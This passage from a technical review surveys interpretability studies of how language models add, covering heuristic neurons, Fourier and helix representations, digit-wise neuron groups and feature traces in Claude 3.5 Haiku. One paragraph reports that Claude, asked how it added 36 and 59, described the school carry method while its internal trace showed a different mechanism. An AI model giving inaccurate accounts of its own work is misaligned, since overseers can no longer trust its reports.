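In the knockout by type, the fitting and other prompts are different sums, and one set could contain more sums that the model only narrowly gets right. For a label such as "result from 500 to 600", the fitting prompts all have large operands, while the others include many easy sums. Part of the larger drop could therefore come from the difficulty of the prompts. Matching the two sets by the model's margin for the right answer would rule this out. The knockout by prompt avoids the problem because it removes both groups of neurons on the same prompts.

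The selection also limits what the tests can show about mistakes. They show that the model needs the heuristic neurons when it succeeds, but a failure might come from weaker contributions by the same neurons or from a different part of the model. The transplants and the repairs by Du and colleagues start from wrong answers, so they partly fill this gap, at least for the Llama 3 models.

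## The same neurons described as waves

When Du and colleagues steered sums towards a wrong last digit, it worked best between neighbouring digits and worst from 9 to 4. This would make sense if the ten digits lay on a circle, with 9 next to 0 and opposite 4. Several groups have described arithmetic in language models this way, with a number as a point on several circles, addition as a rotation, and a neuron's activation rising and falling like a wave as the numbers grow.

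### Numbers on circles

A Fourier feature represents a number $n$ by the pair

$$\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}$$

for some period $T$. The pair marks a point on a circle, and increasing $n$ by $T$ leads back to the same point. With a period of 10, the number 226 sits at 216 degrees, and so does every other number that ends in 6. A period of 2 encodes whether the number is even. A period of 100 encodes the last two digits, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise is enough to confuse them.

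Enough waves can reproduce any pattern over a range of numbers, so the notable finding is that language models seem to use very few periods. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, showed this in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, after training it further on sums of numbers up to 260. They converted the output of each attention and MLP block into logits and split these into waves. Among the fast waves, those with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out. The slow waves raised the logits of numbers of roughly the right size, and the fast ones those of numbers with the right remainder.

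They then removed either the slow waves or the fast waves (those with periods up to about 10) from the blocks' outputs. The intact model got 99.7% of the sums right.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLP blocks | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without the slow waves from the MLP blocks, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right last digit. Without the fast waves from attention, they were off by less than 6. Range and modulo heuristics similarly provide the approximate size and the remainder, but in this model most of the remainder information comes from attention, whereas Nikankin and colleagues found their modulo neurons in MLP blocks. The extra training, which Nikankin and colleagues also point to, may explain the difference. They regard Fourier features as only part of a more complex mechanism.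 However, Zhou and colleagues found the same short periods in GPT-J and Phi-2 without extra training, when the prompt included four solved examples. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), whether such features arise at all can depend on how a model splits numbers into tokens.

### The number helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark looked for waves in three models that had no extra training: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the numbers from 0 to 360 through GPT-J and found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the running state after layer 0. The period of 2 is less certain, because it disappeared from this analysis when they included one more number. The state also changed almost in a straight line from 0 to 99, with a jump at 100.

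They therefore modelled the state for a number $a$ as a mixture of nine quantities,

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right].$$

A line and one circle together trace a helix, like a spiral staircase, so the version with four circles is called a generalized helix.

To test whether the model uses this structure, they took a prompt with a different op1 and replaced the state at the op1 position with the helix fitted to the original op1. They then measured how much the logit of the original answer rose. The table gives the largest rise in any layer of GPT-J for the helix, for the complete original state, and for a summary the same size as the helix that keeps only the nine directions along which the states vary most.

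| Task | Complete state | Helix | Generic summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |

A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility does not explain the result. The helix contains most of what the model uses for addition and subtraction, but it does worse than the generic summary for division and multiplication. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that numbers may have additional structure that other tasks depend on. Their wave account is therefore much narrower than the bag of heuristics, which covers all four operations.

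*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) describes a slightly different arrangement in Llama-3-8B and Mistral 7B, with a separate circle for each decimal digit. The circle for the last digit is the same as a circle of period 10, but the circle for the tens digit differs slightly from a circle of period 100, because the tens digit stays the same from 60 to 69 while a point on the period-100 circle moves with every number.

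### Adding by rotation

On a circle one can add two numbers by adding their angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that language models do this with the "Clock" algorithm, which other researchers had found in very small transformers trained on sums that wrap around at a fixed number, as hours do. With $\theta = 2\pi/T$, it relies on two identities:

$$\cos\theta(a+b) = \cos\theta a\,\cos\theta b - \sin\theta a\,\sin\theta b,$$
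$$\sin\theta(a+b) = \sin\theta a\,\cos\theta b + \cos\theta a\,\sin\theta b.$$

For 18 + 4 with a period of 10, the angle for 18 is 288 degrees, with cosine 0.309 and sine −0.951. The angle for 4 is 144 degrees, with cosine −0.809 and sine 0.588. The first identity gives −0.250 + 0.559 = 0.309, and the second gives 0.769 + 0.182 = 0.951. These are the cosine and sine of 72 degrees, the angle for 22 and every other number that ends in 2. Subtraction uses the same products, with the sign of the sine of $b$ reversed.

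The hard part is the multiplication, since attention can bring the waves for both operands to the last position but the running state only adds them up. The gated MLP blocks in Llama can multiply. Suppose one neuron's gate weights pick out $u = \cos\theta a$ and its other input weights pick out $v = \cos\theta b$. Its activation is $\sigma(u)\,v$, where Llama uses $\sigma(u) = u/(1+e^{-u})$. This isn't yet the product, because $\sigma$ distorts $u$. But a second neuron with the same value vector and all its input weights reversed contributes $\sigma(-u)(-v)$. Since $\sigma(u) - \sigma(-u) = u$, the two together give

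$$\sigma(u)\,v + \sigma(-u)(-v) = uv$$

exactly. Each period needs four products, so eight gated neurons would be enough for it.

This shows that a gated block could carry out the Clock algorithm, but not that training leads to it. Kantamneni and Tegmark offer the identities as a hypothesis and say that they could not isolate the multiplication in any model. GPT-J and Pythia, which have no gates, would have to approximate the products using the curvature of $\sigma$. Small transformers can also add on circles with the "Pizza" algorithm, whose outputs look much like those of the Clock algorithm. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), the waves that the Clock algorithm predicts explained 81% of the variance in artificial outputs built with the Pizza algorithm, and the reverse comparison also gave 81%. A good fit to waves in $a+b$ is therefore weak evidence about which algorithm produced the outputs.

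### Waves in GPT-J's neurons

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J most closely because its plain MLP blocks are easier to analyse. With a short instruction in the prompt, the model correctly answered 80.5% of sums of numbers below 100. At some layers, a nine-parameter helix for the sum $a+b$ reproduced the effect of the hidden state at the last position better than a generic summary with 27 directions.

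Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for the operands to the last position. The MLP blocks of layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and those of layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. This fits the probing results of Nikankin and colleagues, who could first decode GPT-J's answer in layer 17.

About 1% of GPT-J's neurons, 4,587 in all, were enough for 80% of the prompts with the rest mean-ablated. Kantamneni and Tegmark examined each neuron's preactivation, which is the product $x \cdot k_n$ before $\sigma$. In the neurons that mattered most, it rose and fell regularly with $a$, $b$ or $a+b$, and the commonest periods were 2, 5, 10 and 100. They fitted each preactivation $N$ with a sum of straight lines and waves,

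$$N(a,b) = \sum_{t} \left[c_t\, t + \sum_{T} c_{Tt}\cos\frac{2\pi (t - d_{Tt})}{T}\right],$$

where $t$ stands for $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ in turn, $T$ takes the values 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the constants $c$ and $d$ set the height and position of each wave. With the fitted values in place of the real ones, the model kept about 75% of its performance. Neurons up to layer 18 responded mainly to the separate operands, while later ones responded mainly to the sum.

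A neuron whose preactivation had a certain period often favoured output tokens with the same period, though the token patterns were more complicated than simple waves. A period of 200 was also common in these patterns, which may help separate sums below 100 from those above.

A neuron whose preactivation is a wave can look like a heuristic because $\sigma$ flattens the negative half of the wave and leaves evenly spaced bumps. On a heat map of op1 against op2, a wave in $a+b$ with a period of 10 then appears as diagonal stripes ten apart. Nikankin and colleagues would label this pattern a modulo 10 heuristic.

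The evidence is weaker for Llama-3.1-8B. The helix for op1 also worked well there, but the helix for the sum reproduced less of the effect of the last position's state than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that gated MLP blocks lead to additional methods, and they note that the Llama neurons found by Nikankin and colleagues don't look like those in GPT-J. Their best evidence for the Clock algorithm and most of the evidence for the bag of heuristics therefore come from different models.

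They also suggest why a model might use circles when it has a nearly straight number line. They fitted a line closely to GPT-J's number representations ($R^2 = 0.997$) and added numbers by their positions along it. For answers up to 100, fewer than 20% were right, compared with more than 80% for the model itself. Tiny deviations are enough to confuse 57 with 58 on a line, but these numbers are on opposite sides of a circle of period 2.

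### Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues found much clearer waves in Llama-3.1-8B by focusing on the MLP block of layer 18, where the inputs turn into a sum. They already had 16 directions in the running state that carry the sum. For each neuron in the layer, they measured how much of its value vector lies along these directions. Twenty-eight neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, exceeded a threshold of 0.4, which they chose by eye.

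Each of the 28 neurons fires periodically as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Its value vector points into the circle with the same period as its activation. Feucht and colleagues located these circles separately, with probes that predict the cosine and sine of the sum. The value vectors of neurons with different periods are at right angles to each other, so one group can write its result without disturbing another's.

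The ablations show how much accuracy depends on these neurons. The table gives the accuracy for sums of two numbers from 1 to 100 and for calendar questions that add at most one full cycle, such as twelve months.

| Task | Intact model | The 28 set to zero | All others in layer 18 set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
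| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |

Removing 28 neurons does far more damage than removing the other 99.8% of the layer. Keeping these neurons but reversing the signs of their activations reduced accuracy on addition to 3.0%. This fits the description of the neurons as waves, because reversing a wave's sign moves its peak by half a period, so it favours the wrong remainders.

One can draw each neuron's value vector as an arrow on the circle for its period. The neuron's activation sets the arrow's length, and a negative activation reverses its direction. For a given addition prompt, the arrows of the six period-5 neurons add up to an arrow that points roughly to the answer's remainder modulo 5. A single neuron's arrow can only point in two opposite directions, so reaching every position on the circle takes at least two neurons whose arrows lie along different lines.

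The period-2 group consists of the two parity neurons, 10297 and 1712. Their value vectors point almost the same way, but neuron 1712's activation is always negative, so they push in opposite directions. Neuron 10297 fires when one of the numbers being added is even and the other is odd, and neuron 1712 fires only when both are even. The wave description is least exact for this group, because a pure wave in the sum would treat 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 alike, but neuron 1712 responds only to 2 + 6.

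### Months, weekdays and hours

The same neurons matter for questions like "What month is six months after August?". Feucht and colleagues conclude that Llama-3.1-8B adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February, rather than rotating around a circle of twelve months. The model does represent the months on a circle at the position of "August".

The main evidence comes from moving the contents of the sum's directions from a month question into an ordinary addition prompt. At layer 18, this made the model answer with the month question's sum, such as 14, in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. The transfer never made a month more likely. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, yet they produced different numbers after the transfer, so the model had not yet reduced them to a month. A circle for the answer month appeared at the last position only in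 layers 22 to 25.

Many of the wrong answers also seem to come from the conversion. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered every month question whose sum was at most 12, but only 55% of those where the sum wrapped around to the next year. For the questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the transfer still revealed the right sum (30 here) 63% of the time.

Sixteen neurons matter for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, by the same threshold of 0.4. All of them except one in the hours set are among the 28 that matter for addition. The two neurons with a period of 100 matter only for addition, where sums go up to 200.

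Feucht and colleagues also changed the sum directly. They trained probes on ordinary sums to find the circles, then used the probes to move the model's state for a calendar question to the position of another number. On average, the model then gave the month, day or hour for the new number. But they had to make the circles ten times as large as normal, and the results varied from prompt to prompt. Steering worked for "seven months after January" towards most targets and largely failed for "three months after January". They also can't explain how the model numbers the weekdays, since the numbering seemed to be off by four in one experiment. Goodfire, the company where the team worked, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" in its summary, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, because of the exaggerated circles.

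### 18 + 4 with six waves

Suppose the six groups contribute equally to the logits, each as a wave that peaks at the right answer. For 18 + 4, a candidate $c$ then gets the score

$$S(c) = \sum_{T} \cos\frac{2\pi(c-22)}{T}, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100.$$

*Grokking Can Be Steered* reports that small networks trained on sums that wrap around produce logits of this form. The equal weights are a simplification.

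| Candidate | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 20 | T = 50 | T = 100 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6.00 |
| 23 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 3.06 |
| 24 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 3.27 |
| 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 3.12 |
| 42 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 3.50 |
| 122 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6.00 |

Among the numbers from 0 to 99, 22 has the highest combined score by a clear margin, even though every wave except the slowest peaks at several numbers. The wave with a period of 100 could in theory identify 22 by itself, but its score for 23 is only 0.002 lower. The fast waves widen this gap. Without the wave with a period of 2, the lead of 22 over 23 falls from 2.94 to 0.94. This matches what happened when Feucht and colleagues silenced the two parity neurons and probability moved to neighbouring answers.

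The tie between 22 and 122 arises because all six periods divide 100. Feucht and colleagues saw a similar "echo" in their transfers from month questions to addition, where 114 became more likely along with 14 and sometimes overtook it. They suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds digit for calendar sums because those sums never require it. In ordinary addition, something else has to distinguish 22 from 122, and a range neuron would be enough.

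The real contributions are less even than in the table. For "four hours after 18:00", the groups with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 were strongly active, while those with periods of 50 and 100 were nearly inactive. Four equal waves with the shorter periods would give 2, 22 and 42 the same score, so the other layers must supply the approximate size of the answer, at least for this prompt.

### Ranges and remainders as waves

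A modulo neuron can easily be described as a wave. If a neuron's contribution follows a wave in the result with a period of 10 and a peak at 8, then the tenth of prompts with the largest contributions all have results that end in 8. The matching procedure of Nikankin and colleagues would therefore label it as a neuron for results that end in 8. That label leaves out the results that end in 7 or 9, where the wave still has 81% of its peak height. This may be why Du and colleagues could predict digits much better from all the activations than from the strongest ones.

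Some digit patterns also fit the wave description. The top tokens of L31 N2919 all end in 63 or 64, so they lie far apart on the number line but next to each other on a circle of period 100. This makes the neuron look much like a period-100 neuron.

Range neurons correspond to slow waves, but a period of 100 is too short for some of them. Suppose L24 N12439, labeled "result from 150 to 180" in subtraction, followed a wave with peaks at 65, 165 and 265, and its value vector also repeated every 100. Small differences are more common than large ones, so only a third of its strongest prompts would have results near 165, and the neuron would fall below the threshold of 0.6. It must follow a wave with a period of several hundred, or a combination of waves. A helix also includes a straight line, which a neuron can use to respond to size without a wave.

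Other heuristics don't clearly fit this scheme. L29 N1647 responds to differences divisible by 8, a period that Feucht and colleagues didn't find, and the multi-result neurons in division don't look like waves. The two accounts therefore match best on addition, where modulo neurons correspond to fast waves and range neurons to slow ones. It is unclear how much of multiplication and division the waves can describe.

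### Whether a group of neurons is still a bag

The neurons in a Fourier group don't seem to fit Nikankin and colleagues' description of an unordered combination of unrelated heuristics, because their arrows have to add up to the correct angle. Goodfire compares the whole arrangement to a residue number system, which represents a number by its remainders and adds each remainder separately. For 6 + 8, the neurons for period 2 would compute 0, and those for periods 5 and 10 would each compute 4, which together narrow the answer down. One could write this method in a few lines, and it applies to any pair of operands. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) makes a similar argument about small networks, where each neuron picks out a set of numbers with roughly the right remainder and the answer is the number that all the sets share. On this reading,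 a single neuron looks like a heuristic when studied alone, and the algorithm is visible only in the group.

The Clock algorithm would even make individual neurons depend on each other. A single product contains two waves,

$$\cos\theta a\,\cos\theta b = \tfrac12\cos\theta(a+b) + \tfrac12\cos\theta(a-b),$$

and the second has nothing to do with the sum. The product $-\sin\theta a\,\sin\theta b$ contains the same unwanted wave with the opposite sign, so the two cancel it together. In the example with 18 + 4 and a period of 10, the first product is −0.250 although the correct value is 0.309. By itself it pushes the answer the wrong way. A heuristic in the sense of Nikankin and colleagues should be a little helpful without the others.

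One can also read the same results as support for the bag of heuristics. Arrows, like logits, can be added in any order, and no group needs another group's result. The groups also only approximate their remainders, and at least one of the parity neurons responds to a particular combination of operands (both even) instead of to the sum. A network could form such groups by collecting useful patterns until the errors mostly cancelled. Nikankin and colleagues allow that many of the heuristics rely on Fourier features, so finding the waves doesn't refute their account.

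This disagreement is partly about words, but the two readings predict different results from removing part of a group. If the neurons are independent rules of thumb, the correct answer should lose some support but remain the most strongly supported answer within its period. If they carry out the Clock algorithm, the removal should leave an uncancelled wave that shifts the answer in a predictable direction that depends on $a-b$. Feucht and colleagues ablated either all 28 neurons or the parity pair, which doesn't separate the two readings. For addition in layer 18, I would still call the neurons of one period a small mechanism, since their joint output follows the remainder of the sum much more closely than any one of them does. The case for a bag of heuristics is stronger for how the periods combine, and for the multiplication and division heuristics that no one has yet arranged into circles.

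## Accounts by digit and by two parallel paths

A wave with a period of 10 carries the same information as the last decimal digit, so the arithmetic neurons can also be described by the digits they help produce. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Tanja Baeumel and four co-authors argue that Llama-3-8B has separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds of the answer. Researchers at Anthropic found two paths in one of the company's Claude models, one for the last digit and one for the approximate size of the answer.

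### Sorting neurons by digit

Baeumel's group gave Llama-3-8B 1,000 additions and 1,000 subtractions of three-digit numbers, each after one solved example. None of the problems involves a carry or a borrow, and the model got all of them right. For each digit position, the researchers sorted the prompts by the pair of digits there. "347 + 231 =" and "217 + 651 =" fall into the same class for the units, because both pair a 7 with a 1. They then gave every MLP neuron a Fisher score for that position:

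$$F = \frac{\sum_c n_c\,(\mu_c - \mu)^2}{\sum_c n_c\,\sigma_c^2}.$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of prompts in class $c$, $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation on those prompts, and $\mu$ is the mean activation over all prompts. The score is high when the activation varies a lot between digit pairs and little among prompts with the same pair.

The numerator and denominator add up to the neuron's total variation, so the digit pair accounts for a share $F/(1+F)$ of it. For addition, a neuron joined the units group at a score of 0.6, the tens group at 0.5 and the hundreds group at 0.9, or shares of 38%, 33% and 47%. Random activations would score below 0.1, so noise is not a problem, but more than half of a neuron's variation can be unrelated to the digit its group stands for. The researchers also tried seven thresholds and reported the one that worked best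 for each group, so the results below are slightly optimistic.

Together the three groups include most of the neurons in each relevant layer. At thresholds of 0.7 or more, they share less than 2% of their members, which the researchers interpret as a first sign that the model handles the digits separately. Some of this separation follows from how the score is calculated. If the digits at the three positions vary independently, the shares of a neuron's variation that they explain can't add up to more than 100%. If a neuron scored 0.7 for each of two positions, those two would explain 82% of its variation, and at thresholds above 1 no neuron could belong to two groups.

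### Changing one digit at a time

The causal test doesn't have this problem. In one example, the first prompt is "347 + 231 =" (answer 578) and the second is "261 + 512 =" (answer 773). The researchers replace the units group's activations at the last position of the first prompt with those from the second. If the group controls only the units digit, the model should answer 573.

In the experiments, the two prompts share one operand and differ in every digit of the other. The researchers used 200 such pairs per test and swapped activations from the layer where the differing operand arrives (15 for op2, 16 for op1) up to layer 24. The table shows how often the model's top answer became the intended mixture of digits when op2 differed. OLMo 2 7B is an open model about the same size as Llama-3-8B.

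| Model | Operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama-3-70B | Addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | Subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

Swapping the hundreds group of neurons in Llama-3-8B raised the average probability of the intended answer from 0.23% to 45.79%. Answers that also took another digit from the second prompt gained at most about 5 percentage points. This is good evidence that the group acts mainly on one digit, since swapping thousands of neurons could easily have carried over the whole answer.

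The swaps are less clean for the units. In Llama-3-8B, the probability of the original answer fell by 79 points, but that of the intended answer rose by only 31. Another 11 points went to the answer with both its tens and its units from the second prompt, and about 30 went to answers that don't combine digits from the two results. The change in the tens digit suggests that some neurons in the units group respond to the last two digits together, as L31 N2919 does with results ending in 64.

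Du and colleagues changed the last digit more often with only 50 neurons per digit. Their method differs in several ways, but the comparison suggests that most neurons in these large groups have little effect on the output.

The researchers also tested Gemma 2 9B, which reads and writes numbers one digit at a time and so has to produce only the "5" of 578 at the "=" sign. There the hundreds group covers 70% to 90% of the neurons per layer. A tens group appears in layers 28 to 31 and then shrinks drastically, and there is no units group. The researchers suggest that the model looks one digit ahead to check for a carry. Gemma's output format forces this digit-by-digit order, so separate digit groups are more surprising in Llama, which has to produce all three digits at once.

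### Sums with a carry

Carries make digits depend on each other, and Baeumel et al. tested them separately. They swapped the units group in "347 + 231 =" with activations from "347 + 415 =", where 7 + 5 makes 12. If the units group also passed the carry to the rest of the model, the answer should be 582, but 572 gained by far the most probability. Similarly, after a swap of the tens group, 528 gained much more probability than 628, the answer with a carry.

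So the units group does not pass a carry to the tens group, although column addition would require it to. The researchers conclude that a separate mechanism probably handles carries. Range neurons could do this, since they respond to the approximate size of the sum.

Sums without carries pose a difficulty for the digit account. In these sums, the hundreds digit of the result is the sum of the two hundreds digits, so a neuron that responds when the hundreds digits add up to 9 behaves the same as one that responds to results between 900 and 999. A sum with a carry, such as 448 + 471 = 919, could distinguish them, because its hundreds digits add up to 8 but its result is between 900 and 999.

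### Heuristics inside the digit groups

Baeumel's team then looked for heuristics among the 20 highest-scoring neurons of each group in each layer, 600 neurons in all. They drew heat maps of each neuron's average activation for every pair of digits and found patterns much like those of Nikankin and colleagues.

| Neuron | Group | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| L19 N136 | Units | Result is even |
| L21 N2862 | Units | Result ends in 6 |
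| L15 N425 | Units | op2 ends in 2 |
| L17 N232 | Tens | Tens digit of op1 is 0 |
| L23 N2705 | Hundreds | Result is 900 to 999 |

A neuron's heuristic usually matched its digit group. The researchers therefore suggest that a heuristic neuron is part of a digit group, though they call the analysis preliminary and didn't count how many neurons fit this pattern.

The match is weak evidence for a division by digit, because the selection method nearly guarantees it. Whether a number is even depends only on its last digit, so a parity neuron will score high for the units and low for the other positions. A better test would be to count the important neurons whose patterns depend on several digits. For example, whether a result falls between 150 and 180 depends on the hundreds and tens digits, and whether it is divisible by 8 depends on all three digits. Neurons for such patterns can have modest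 Fisher scores at every position, so the method tends to miss the heuristics that would be evidence against a division by digit.

Addition and subtraction also share few of their top-scoring neurons. Among the 100 highest-scoring neurons in each layer, the average overlap is 19% for the units, 9% for the tens and 20% for the hundreds. By contrast, two of the lists from Nikankin and colleagues share about 70% of their neurons. Those lists rank neurons by their effect on the answer, and a neuron can matter for both operations while following a digit closely in only one.

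### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Because the model's neurons often respond to several unrelated things, they trained a substitute for its MLP blocks and analyzed that instead. The substitute approximates the blocks' output with 30 million learned units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each prompt, they kept the model's original attention patterns, added a correction for whatever the features missed, and traced which features influenced each other and the answer.

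To see what a feature responds to, researchers plotted its activity at the "=" sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, the trace splits into two paths.

| Stage | Path for the size | Path for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Detect an operand | Add something near 57 | Add something that ends in 9 |
| Look up the pair | Near 36 plus near 60 | Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
| Describe the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

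Together, the two descriptions of the sum favour 95, much as a range neuron and a last-digit neuron together favour an answer in Llama. The size path places the sum in the nineties without carrying the 1 from 6 + 9.

Lindsey and colleagues compare the middle stage to a lookup table, because the model has apparently memorised the sums of one-digit numbers. The feature for 6 and 9 responds to the digits in either order, so it covers two of the ten ordered digit pairs whose sum ends in 5. It is narrower than a neuron for "result ends in 5" and acts earlier in the trace.

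The same feature is also active in texts that contain no explicit sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where an observation had started at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to end in 5. It was also active in an academic citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which appeared in 1995. The journal began in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus its number. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is a stronger test than the trace because it changes activity in Claude itself and its expected result is a specific wrong answer.

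In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9 by default. Other features detect that a multiplication follows, and the model uses the 9 to compute 27. A feature for a partial sum can therefore pass its result to a later stage, rather than only raising the score of a final token.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding 3, 5 and 1. A trace of the model's answer in this question format contained the same features as before, with no sign of the school method. They attribute this to the model having learned to add and to describe addition separately, the latter by imitating explanations in its training text. A model's own description is therefore poor evidence of which algorithm it uses.

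The researchers acknowledge most of the study's limits. They found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present the published cases as successes. The trace describes the substitute model, not Claude itself, so its claims about Claude need confirmation from experiments on the real model. The units may also affect the results, because training that rewards rarely active features favors on-off detectors. It might split a smooth wave of period 10 into ten separate detectors, one for each last digit. Arora and colleagues similarly worry that sparse autoencoders, a related technique, may rest on unjustified assumptions about the geometry of features.

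### Last digits in single neurons

Arora and colleagues looked for the same kinds of features among the real neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chat version of the model that Feucht and colleagues studied. They asked it all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each sum, they used gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed, directly or through later layers, to the combined logits of the five leading candidates. They kept the neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of this total.

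They then measured how well each neuron's contribution separates sums of one kind, such as those ending in 7, from the rest. They used the AUROC, which in this example is the probability that a randomly chosen sum ending in 7 gets a larger contribution than a randomly chosen sum with a different last digit. A value of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 or 0 means perfect separation, with the sums ending in 7 getting the larger contributions at 1 and the smaller ones at 0.

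For every last digit, at least one neuron had an AUROC above 0.93. The best, L21 N10677, reached 0.999 for sums ending in 1. Anthropic's finding of last-digit features therefore also holds for single neurons, at least in this model. Three neurons passed a looser cut-off of 0.8 for two digits each: L19 N12494 for 0 and 1, L20 N3964 for 6 and 7, and L19 N10804 for 8 and 9. The two digits are adjacent in each case, as expected if the contribution followed a wave.

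The neurons for the tens digit are noisier, and Arora and colleagues suspect that they approximate the size of the sum rather than detect the digit, but this can't be true of all of them. Sums with a tens digit of 4 lie in the 40s or the 140s, in roughly equal numbers, so a neuron that responded to only one of these ranges could reach an AUROC of at most about 0.77. L22 N568 reaches 0.965, so it must respond to both. L19 N5338 passes the cut-off for tens digits of 2 and 7, which correspond to sums 50 apart. This spacing fits one of the periods that Feucht and colleagues found.

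Many of these neurons are also active outside arithmetic. Arora and colleagues compared them with descriptions that another language model wrote from the texts that most activate each neuron. The description of L24 N8034, which contributes when the tens digit of a sum is 6, mentions Lyndon B. Johnson, an American president of the 1960s.

### Why two searches disagree about remainders

To check for false positives, Arora and colleagues also searched for neurons that track remainders after division by each number from 2 to 9. They found one that distinguishes odd from even sums and one, in the last layer, that detects sums divisible by 5. For 3, 7 and 9, no neuron did much better than chance. Scores for 4, 6 and 8 were higher but generally below 0.8, except for the parity neuron's.

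Nikankin and colleagues, by contrast, found neurons for several other remainders. Scope explains part of the difference. Arora's search covered only addition and only the remainder of the sum, so it could not have found the subtraction neuron for multiples of 8, the multiplication neuron for multiples of 13, or L17 N1463, which responds to the operands' remainders. But Naganna and colleagues counted 596 labels for remainders of the result in addition, which scope does not explain.

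Some of the neurons matched to remainders may instead respond to the last digit. Suppose a neuron contributes most to sums that end in 8, and its contributions to all other sums are in random order. Under the matching rule, its overlap with "result is even" and with "result has remainder 3 modulo 5" would be 0.56 each. A slight preference for other sums of either kind would raise the corresponding overlap above the threshold of 0.6. The remainders that Arora and colleagues did find, for 2, 5 and 10, are exactly those that the last digit determines.

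The two tests can also classify the same neuron differently. A neuron might rank 60% of the sums divisible by 8 at the top of its list and scatter the other 40% at random below. It would barely qualify for the label from Nikankin and colleagues, but its AUROC would be about 0.77, just under the 0.8 threshold. The AUROC test isn't always stricter, however. If the neuron's contributions to sums that are and aren't divisible by 8 follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.8 corresponds to an overlap of only about 0.42, too low for the label.

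Nikankin and colleagues base labels about the result on a neuron's contribution to the correct answer's logit. If a neuron's activation were 2 on every addition and its value vector favoured multiples of 8, this contribution would be largest on sums divisible by 8. The neuron would get the label even though its activation doesn't depend on the sum. Arora's method can instead understate a neuron's effect, because it adds up the contributions to five candidates. If these are neighbouring numbers and a neuron raises 96 but lowers 95 and 97, its contributions partly cancel.

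The smaller operands may matter as well. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300, so their sums reach 600, while Arora's stop at 198. Arora's search would miss a remainder neuron that is active only on sums above 198.

The second search also missed the two parity neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in layer 18. One responds only when both operands are even, which covers half of the even sums, so its AUROC can't exceed 0.75. The other responds to odd sums and should have scored close to 1, so either it contributed less than 0.5% to the logits or it behaves differently in the chat model.

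On balance, remainders that the last digit determines (modulo 2, 5 and 10) are well established for addition, while the evidence for remainders modulo 3, 7 or 9 is very thin. Remainders modulo 4, 6 and 8 remain an open question. Computing both scores for the same neurons on the same sums could settle much of this.

### How much hangs on the word "algorithm"

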